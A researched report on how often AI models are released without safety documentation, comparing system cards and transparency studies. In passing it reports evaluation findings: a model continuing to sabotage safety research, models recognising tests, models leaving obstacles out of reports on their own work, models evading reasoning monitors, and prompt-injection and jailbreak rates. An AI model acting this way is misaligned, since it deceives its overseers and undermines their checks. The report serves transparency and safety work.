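# AI models released without safety documentation: how often it happens, where and why

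## What safety documentation is and how a release can lack it

AI safety documentation is what a developer publishes about the risks of its AI model. It usually consists of a model card or system card, the results of safety tests, and a policy on what people may use the model for. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, and California and the European Union now require some of them from some companies. Documentation ranges from a report of more than 300 pages to a single paragraph, and some models are released with none. Any figure for how often that happens depends on what counts as a release, what counts as a document, and how late a document can be and still count.

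### The documents and their readers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written by a group of researchers mostly at Google, proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages that developers would publish with every trained model. The template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the age, sex or skin type of the people a system analyses), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. It calls for results broken down by group because commercial face-recognition systems had worked worse for darker-skinned women, which came to light only after the systems were in use. The two worked examples are a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, which are very different from a model that might help someone build a weapon.

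Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for many readers, including engineers choosing between models, software developers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions who might want a remedy. There is some evidence that users pay attention to the cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that they had a moderate effect on downloads.

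A system card originally covered more than a model card. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described it as an account of a whole product, which may combine several models. OpenAI had told the agency that a product's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Companies now use both names for the report they publish at launch on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. These reports have grown quickly. Anthropic's cards had six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers.

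Governments and safety researchers usually care most about a system card's dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act beyond human control. Companies also use the results in their launch decisions.

Usage policies and safety frameworks normally apply to a whole company. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the company's models. A safety framework sets out which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Staff who approve launches use the framework as a guide, and outsiders can hold the company to it. A company can have both and still release a model without a document specific to that model.

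### What a full system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, is an example of a complete document. Both names refer to the same trained model. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra filters on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those filters to a small number of vetted partners. After a changelog and a two-page summary, the card runs as follows.

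| Part | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 12–14 | Training data, usage policy, new safeguards, outside testing |
| Safety-framework evaluations | 15–56 | Chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions |
| Cyber | 57–68 | Skill at exploiting software flaws, attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 69–86 | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
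| Agentic safety | 87–97 | Misuse of the model as an agent, attacks through hidden instructions |
| Alignment assessment | 98–216 | Deception, recklessness, sabotage, awareness of tests |
| Model welfare | 217–250 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 251–306 | Benchmark scores |
| Appendix | from 307 | Interview results, blocked websites |

The biological section illustrates the level of detail. Under Anthropic's framework, a model crosses the lower of two thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. In one defensive exercise, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an AI specialist and spent 16 hours working on how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease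 specialist did better than all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold, but calls its decision about the higher one "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Readers who disagree with Anthropic's judgment can use the published evidence to argue against it.

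The card also reports how Fable 5 responded to requests that clearly broke the usage policy, in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an app adds to every conversation), the model gave a harmless response to 96.94% of them. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers included the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, which assesses what AI systems can do.

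The changelog records two rounds of corrections within 16 days. In one, Anthropic changed the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the card for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The format has changed less. The section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, follows much the same order.

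### Forms of absence

A release can fall short of this in at least six ways. The examples that mention no company are invented.

- No document: in March 2024 NTIA found nothing for Google's Bard chat service, although Google had published a card for the model underneath.
- A late document: a company opens a model to customers on March 1 and posts the system card on April 20.
- A document without results: a card lists languages, licence and intended uses, then mentions "extensive safety testing" and gives no figures.
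- A document for a sibling version: most of the alignment tests in the June card concern Mythos 5, so a user of Fable 5 has to rely on results for a model without Fable's filters.
- An unannounced update: a company puts a retrained model behind an existing product name and leaves the old card online.
- An anonymous preview: a model appears under a code name on a site where the public compares chatbots, and no developer claims it.

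Closely related models can often reasonably share safety documentation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share their trained parameters, and Anthropic marks which version each test used. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. Whether relying on earlier cards is enough depends on how much the new model differs from the old one, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

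Updates are harder to deal with because a product can change while its model stays the same. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 safeguard results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it revises system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. These revisions can have a large effect. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with the one from Anthropic's own app. The 96% figure could become outdated if Anthropic rewrote that prompt.

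### Why counts disagree

The share of models released without safety documentation depends on which releases are counted. Hugging Face alone would add many thousands, most of them of no interest to anyone worried about severe harm. Counting only frontier models, the most capable of their time, is more manageable, but laws and companies define that group differently. Restricted releases also complicate the count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is a full report on a model that the company never made generally available. A count of public releases would leave out that report, and would also miss any company that gave partners a similar model without documentation.

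Timing also matters. A card published six weeks after launch is useful to later customers and historians, but it comes too late for the people who relied on the model in those six weeks and for anyone who might have objected to the release.

Whether a release counts as documented also depends on how much a document must contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside testers. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine points of context, such as who did the testing, what access the testers had and what conflicts of interest they might have. The average score was 0.86, where 1 means minimal information. If a report had to average at least 1 to count as a document, 13 of the 20 would fail, but only two would fail if the threshold were 0.5.

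Ten hypothetical releases show how much these choices can change a result. Release E is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

| Release | Kind | Document | Safety results included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New flagship | Launch day | Yes |
| B | New flagship | Launch day | Yes |
| C | New flagship | 20 days later | Yes |
| D | New flagship | 60 days later | Yes |
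| E | New open-weight model | Launch day | No |
| F | Cheaper version of A | Launch day, one page pointing to A's card | No |
| G | New mid-sized model | None | – |
| H | Unannounced update of B | None | – |
| I | Preview for selected partners | None | – |
| J | Anonymous preview | None | – |

A broad count takes in all ten. A narrow one keeps the seven new models that a developer released to the public under its own name, A to G. The share "undocumented" then comes out like this:

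| Deadline | All ten, any document | All ten, results required | Seven, any document | Seven, results required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch day | 60% | 80% | 43% | 71% |
| Within 30 days | 50% | 70% | 29% | 57% |
| No deadline | 40% | 60% | 14% | 43% |

The strictest reading gives 80%. On its own, changing the denominator lowers the share to 71%, allowing 30 days lowers it to 70%, and accepting any document lowers it to 60%. With all three choices at their most lenient, the share is 14%. A critic could correctly quote 80% and a company 14% for the same ten releases.

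### Unpublished tests and long documents

Even a careful count of this kind measures only what companies publish. Companies normally test before they publish, and they may keep the results internal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI described some of its safety work and promised the details in a system card at launch. If the card had never appeared, the work would still have been done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is redacted and includes notes on how it covers unreleased models, so some of the analysis exists in a fuller form than the public has seen. Companies may also share results with governments in confidence.

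A company that doesn't disclose its safety tests isn't entitled to the benefit of the doubt, because outsiders can't tell a test it kept private from one that nobody ran. NTIA similarly complained that published cards differ so much that readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

A long system card can still have weaknesses, as an outside review of the June card shows. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. They also objected that Anthropic reported declines in safety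 quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They saw similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, and rated Anthropic's above both for comparing its models with others and for disclosing when test material had leaked into training data.

The card only partly supports the objection about declines. Simula reports that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, based on UK AI Security Institute figures of 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview. But the institute got these figures by giving the model a transcript in which it had already begun sabotaging research and observing whether it continued. Without such a start, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. The institute still called the increase noteworthy, and Anthropic's opening summary leaves it out.

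The reviewers' case on self-harm seems weaker. Mythos 5 handled 54% of long conversations appropriately, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview, but each figure has a margin of error of 13 to 14 points, and Anthropic does mention "some regressions" in its summary.

The complaint applies best to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to its two recent predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and highlights a record result on an outside benchmark. In tests of web browsing without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. "Comparable" is therefore defensible for Opus 4.8 but generous for Mythos Preview. New safeguards brought the rate to zero, but Anthropic had yet to deploy them across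 its products.

Simula also criticised a covert safeguard that weakened the model's performance on some advanced tasks. In the first version of the *System Card*, Anthropic disclosed that its limits on helping people build rival AI models would "not be visible to the user", so people could learn of the safeguard from the card but not from using the model. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a switch to an older model, and its apps notify users of the switch.

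The reviewers could make most of these points only because Anthropic had published the numbers, which is an argument for long cards. But a reader in a hurry would have stopped at the summary on pages 3 and 4 and missed the browsing figures on page 97.

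## Studies that score or count what developers publish

Five research projects published since November 2025 have scored or counted what AI developers disclose. They broadly agree that developers report a new model's capabilities far more often than its safety test results. They disagree, in one case completely, about which companies disclose most. None measured the share of releases that come without safety documentation.

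### Capability results and risk results

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship models that 13 companies offered in May 2025. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which people build other products. Twelve companies tested their model's capabilities before release and published the results at release. The exception was Midjourney, which makes image generators. Only four companies did the same for risks: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

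A company could fail this item by not testing for risks, keeping the results private, publishing them late or giving too little detail, and the count of four doesn't separate these cases. On the study's other items, fewer companies disclosed the information as the questions became more demanding. Nine listed the risks they had considered, five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published tests of whether their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

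Usage policies are far more common, and all 13 companies had published one. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than about risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risk results could help someone who later sues the company.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found a similar imbalance in newer models. It lists which public benchmarks developers reported for seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1. Almost all the developers gave results on the main capability benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Most results are missing for nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behaviour, including BBQ, which tests for social bias, and StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists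 attempts to get around its safeguards. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT.

The empty entries are weak evidence about how much testing developers do. Stanford HAI notes that leading companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely report results on benchmarks that other companies use. A developer that designs its own safety tests could publish 300 pages of results and still leave almost every entry in the table empty. The table does show that customers can't compare the safety of these models the way they compare coding skill, which is a real shortcoming but a different one from missing documentation.

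### What the Transparency Index measures

Wan and colleagues also gave each company a total score, which has attracted more attention than the count of risk results. A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Thirty-four indicators cover how the company built the model, including its training data, computing power, labour and costs. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Only ten of the 100 fall under the headings of risks and model mitigations, which are closest to the core of a system card.

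The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers used public sources to compile reports on six others. Two team members separately scored every indicator, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to make an initial response.

The mean score on the index was 40.69. IBM received 95, the highest score in any of the three editions, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM disclosed information that hardly any other company does, including a breakdown of the roughly $10 million it spent on its Granite model. But a model that costs so little to build is far from the frontier, so IBM's openness is weak evidence of how the developers of the most capable models behave.

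The total is also a poor guide to safety documentation, as the scores of nine of the companies show:

| Company | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Model mitigations (of 5) | Risk results at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Google | 41 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 3 | No |
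| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 0 | No |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | No |

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored more than twice as high as OpenAI, although OpenAI published risk results at release and Writer didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic lost most of their points on subjects other than risk, and each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how it built its model. The last three columns are therefore a much better guide than the total to whether a new model will come with a proper safety report.

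Wan and colleagues report that four groups scored above the mean:

- developers of open-weight models
- companies that sell mainly to other businesses
- companies that wrote their own reports for the index
- signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

These findings overlap because IBM belongs to all four groups, and AI21 Labs and Writer belong to three each. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, the open-weight developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which average about 30. Without IBM and Writer, the signatories average about 32. Amazon, the only other company in the business-focused group, scored 39. Of the four other companies that wrote their own reports, only Google reached the mean, and only barely. Anthropic outscored all four without submitting a report. Three unusually open companies therefore account for most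 of the pattern, so it would be risky to use it to predict how the next open-weight developer or EU signatory will behave.

US companies averaged higher than the rest, partly because they include IBM. Without IBM, the US average is 36.5, compared with 29 for the two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### The fall in scores since 2024

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the latest edition in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the drop is weaker evidence of a decline than that title suggests, because the researchers changed both the questions and the companies.

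Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of earlier ones, and nine were unchanged. Some changes were meant to raise the standard. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of development.

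According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all 14 developers scored that year supplied reports. Many used them to publish information for the first time, on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which explains much of the rise from 37 to 58. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral, which had both taken part in 2024, did not.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by two. Every company faced the same new questions, so drops as large as Meta's and Mistral's probably have other causes too. But it is unclear how much of the overall 17-point fall came from companies publishing less, and the scores don't show that safety reports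 in particular became rarer.

The scoring process also shows that researchers can easily miss published information, so one search that finds nothing is not strong evidence that nothing exists. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Wan and colleagues separately used a search agent built on Claude to check the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had overlooked for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found for eight.

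The index is also becoming dated because its 2025 edition covers OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3, which have all had several successors.

### Opposite verdicts on xAI

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic achieved about 80% of the available points. One of the paper's charts also includes Meta in this group. Most other providers scored below 60%. The Transparency Index put xAI joint last in the same month.

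The researchers automated the whole process, as follows:

1. Their program takes one model and one topic, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).
2. It writes search queries and collects extracts from model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories.
3. Three language models read the extracts, and each labels the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent".
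4. The majority label becomes the result for that topic.
5. The program multiplies the results by fixed weights and adds them up to a score out of 100.

Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, which makes the method attractive for tracking hundreds of releases. The paper leaves some details unexplained, such as why it describes 23 topics but lists 36 in its table of weights. A more serious weakness is that Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison between the language models' labels and human readers' judgments.

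The study found the largest gaps in safety topics. Each topic was worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. Documentation lost 148 points (74%) for deception, 124 (62%) for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and 116 (58%) for child safety. Since a model could lose at most four points on a topic, at least 37 of the 50 must have lacked a detailed account of deception, at least 31 of hallucinations and at least 29 of child safety.

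These totals depend partly on how each topic is weighted. Refusals and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) are worth one point each, so neither could lose more than 50 points even if no developer mentioned it. The sample also includes vision models, and for some of them a missing deception test may not matter much.

The contradiction over xAI comes from several differences between the two studies:

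| | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model | Grok 3 | Paper reviews the Grok 4.1 card; its text doesn't list the 50 scored models |
| Evidence | Company documents, checked by researchers and sent to the company for correction | Extracts from an automated web search |
| Judges | Two researchers | Three language models |
| Scale | Point or no point | Detailed, mentioned or absent |
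| Weight on data, computing and other inputs | 34% | 20% |
| Weight on risks, safety tests and mitigations | About 10% | 49% |
| Result for xAI | 14 | About 80% |

The scoring weights alone can produce a large gap between a company's two scores. Suppose a company publishes thorough safety results but nothing about how it built its model or what happens after release. In the Atlas, it would lose 15 points for training data and 5 for hardware, software and energy use, and could still score 80. In the Transparency Index, it would lose all 34 points for how it built the model. It would also lose 22 for usage data, social impact, monitoring and accountability, most of which the Atlas leaves out, so it could score at most 44.

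The Atlas also gives more credit for basic facts. It awards up to 16 of its points for items such as the developer's name, the version, the release date, and the model's input and output types. An ordinary product announcement would cover most of these.

But different weights can't explain why xAI scored 14 in the Transparency Index and about 80 in the Atlas. Four of the 14 points were for information about the release, three for xAI's usage policy, three for its rules on model behaviour, two for safeguards that customers can use, and two for capabilities and computing. xAI scored nothing for risks or model mitigations. In the Atlas, the sections on critical risks, safety evaluation and risk mitigation are worth 49 points, so a company that scored nothing in them could get at most 51. A score of about 80 means the program found a good deal of safety information where the Transparency Index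 team had found almost none.

One likely reason is that xAI had published more in the meantime. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed a model card for Grok 4.1, dated November 2025, and describe it as focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. These topics fall under the two most heavily weighted sections in their scoring, safety evaluation and critical risk. The Transparency Index covered Grok 3, which was xAI's flagship model half a year earlier.

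Meta's results suggest that newer documents don't fully explain the difference between the studies, since both examined the documentation for Llama 4. In the Transparency Index, Meta earned one of five points for risks and none for model mitigations, although it had submitted its own report and could point the researchers to anything they had missed. In the Atlas, it scored around 80%. That average may include other Meta models, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

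The two teams also judged evidence differently. In the Transparency Index, a disclosure earns a point only if it meets a written standard, and a vague statement earns nothing. In the Atlas, language models decide whether a passage is "substantive, specific, and actionable", and the paper implies that superficial statements still earn partial credit. Wan and colleagues found that their own search agent sometimes retrieved material that looked relevant but wasn't, and that it often took an expert to notice. If the Atlas program made the same mistake, it would have overestimated how much companies disclose, particularly companies that people write about a lot online.

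The Transparency Index is therefore the better source on whether xAI published safety results with Grok 3. The Atlas is reasonable evidence that xAI's documents had improved by late 2025, but its 80% figure doesn't show that xAI reports on safety as thoroughly as Anthropic does.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations by company

Neither study covers tests for the most severe risks in much detail. The latest broad comparison on that subject is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas.

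The risk assessment area is closest to the contents of a system card. It covers a company's dangerous-capability evaluations, how hard testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and trials of whether a model helps people cause harm. It also covers outside testing before release, independent review of the company's own tests, and rewards for people who report flaws. The grades below are from this edition and from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

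| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F |

Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. Google DeepMind's model cards gave less detail than OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. Meta ran more evaluations than before, but none for manipulation. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" at xAI, including no data on whether its model could automate AI research. The institute found little or nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

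The reviewers also found that none of the leading companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work.

Six of the eight companies in both editions received a lower grade in the second, but this doesn't necessarily mean they published less. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and graded only the areas they knew, and a new reviewer joined in 2026. The institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't trace Anthropic's fall from B to C+ to a particular missing test. Evidence collection also ended six days before the date on Anthropic's long system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

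A company can also get an F despite having published something about safety. In another part of the report, reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with openly disclosing its models' tendency to act against their developer's intentions. A company with an F may have done safety testing too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that what companies disclose is true.

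Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, while DeepSeek and Mistral each received a D-. None of the ten indicators behind these grades covers whether a company publishes a system card with a new model, so a company could publish an excellent one with every model and still get a low grade. The indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts, supports safety legislation, has signed various pledges, answered the institute's survey and endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

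### Bias, environmental costs and labour

Severe misuse and loss of control are only some of the risks that a developer might document. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at seven others:

- bias and stereotyping
- sensitive or harmful content
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

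The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 183 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 152 came only from people outside the developers. The researchers started from well-known lists of models, including the Transparency Index and a popular chatbot leaderboard, and included official variants of the same model. The sample is much larger than in the other studies and includes models from universities and nonprofits as well as companies.

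Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time in some important areas, including bias and environmental impact. The average may have fallen because the same developers are reporting less, or because developers who never reported much now account for more of the releases. In either case, a typical recent release report contains less information about these subjects than one from a few years ago.

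Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Some of this difference probably comes from how the team found its sources. The team included developers' reports because they accompanied models, regardless of what the reports contained. It found many of the outside studies by searching for evaluations of particular social impacts, so those studies were bound to cover such impacts. The comparison shows that information on bias is often available somewhere, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders are generally more conscientious.

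Outsiders can test a released model for stereotypes, but they can't determine how much its training cost, where the data came from or what the company paid its content moderators. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers at companies and nonprofits about why they report so little of this. The interviews suggest that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless they help win users or a regulation requires them.

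The Transparency Index results are consistent with this account. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask about training data and risks before they build a product on someone else's model. Amazon has such customers too but scored 39, so having them isn't enough to make a company transparent. The interviews were about social impacts, so they don't necessarily explain why a company would withhold results on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Reuel and colleagues left joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute out of their scores because those evaluations mostly deal with such dangers.

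### From scores to frequencies

Several of these results can be turned into a share of models or companies that lacked something. The shares range from zero to 86%:

| Source | Group | What was missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 flagship models, May 2025 | Rules on permitted and prohibited uses | 0% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 model cards on Hugging Face | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 35% |
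| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies, June 2026 | A passing grade for risk assessment | 44% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 flagship models, May 2025 | Risk results published at release | 69% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models, late 2025 | A detailed account of deception | At least 74% |
| Stanford HAI | Seven prominent models | Results on more than two of nine safety benchmarks | 86% |

The 69% figure comes closest to measuring how often developers release models without safety results, because it accounts for both content and timing. But it covers only 13 companies, with one model each, so a change in two companies' behaviour would move it by 15 percentage points. It also groups companies that published nothing on risks with others that published something late or incomplete. The 13 companies include makers of image generators and business software, whose models raise fewer concerns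 about severe harm than those of OpenAI or Google.

Agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some of their material. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its statement that AI companies became less transparent in 2025 from the Transparency Index, so it isn't a second finding. Reuel and colleagues also used the Transparency Index as one of their sources for choosing models.

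Measuring how often safety documentation is missing would require a list of all releases in some period, with the date of each and the date and contents of whatever the developer published about it. None of the five projects compiled such a list. Three of them concentrate on flagships or other prominent models and largely leave out cheaper versions, unannounced updates and previews. Companies have the most reason to document the models that get the most attention, so safety results are probably missing for a larger share of all releases than of flagships.

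## What came with the newest model from each major developer

In early December 2026, the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic both had full system cards with results on severe risks, and outside groups had tested both models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, describes three weeks of biology tests on OpenAI's model. No system card turned up for the newest model from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In October, Google DeepMind published a long safety report on one Gemini 4 model and announced a stronger one, but it is unclear whether the stronger model has its own report. There is too little firm evidence to say what came with the newest models from eight other large developers.

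A dash in the table means there is no firm evidence either way. "Not found" means a search found no document, although one may exist. "2025" in the policy column means Wan and colleagues found a usage policy when they scored the company's flagship for the Transparency Index. The models listed for Meta and DeepSeek are the latest in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection, but either company may have released a newer one. The models listed for Amazon, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai are likely but unconfirmed flagships.

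| Developer | Model | Release (2026) | Card | Dangerous-capability results | Usage policy | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Launch day | Numbers | 2025 | AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Sequitur Research |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Within two days | Numbers | Yes | AI Security Institute, METR |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | – | – | 2025 | – |
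| xAI | Grok 4.7 | September 21 | Not found | None on release page | Yes | None on release page |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Yes, date unclear | – | 2025 | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | Ergo | – | – | – | 2025 | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | – | – | – | 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4-Pro | August | Yes, date unclear | – | 2025 | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | – |
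| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | – | 2025 | – |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released two models on November 17. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a more efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated the same day, covers both models. It has separate sections on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

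OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reached High for self-improvement. Sol did not reach that level, so a system card covering only one model would have misled users of the other.

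OpenAI put several unflattering findings in the card's overview. Both models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted what they refuse. Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but doubts that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. The overview covered the main declines, which the overview of Anthropic's June card did not always do.

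*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of the new biology tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent methods for computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately. In the third, from the outside group Sequitur Research, the model tries to carry out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. OpenAI calls the first two exploratory. All three test for skills that might lead to the ability to help someone make a weapon, but none measures that ability directly.

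SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has published its own account of what happened before the launch:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to Astra |
| October 30 | It sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI provides updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases Astra |
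| December 2 | SecureBio publishes a summary |

The preliminary findings included a serious problem with Astra's refusals. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse such requests and also runs separate filters around the model. With the filters off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in pre-release testing, but the first version of Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards also refused every request throughout the testing.

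People using the public product would therefore probably not have noticed the weakness. It still mattered, because attackers can sometimes get around filters, and OpenAI can switch the filters off for trusted customers. The episode is good evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release, at least when the developer has time to respond.

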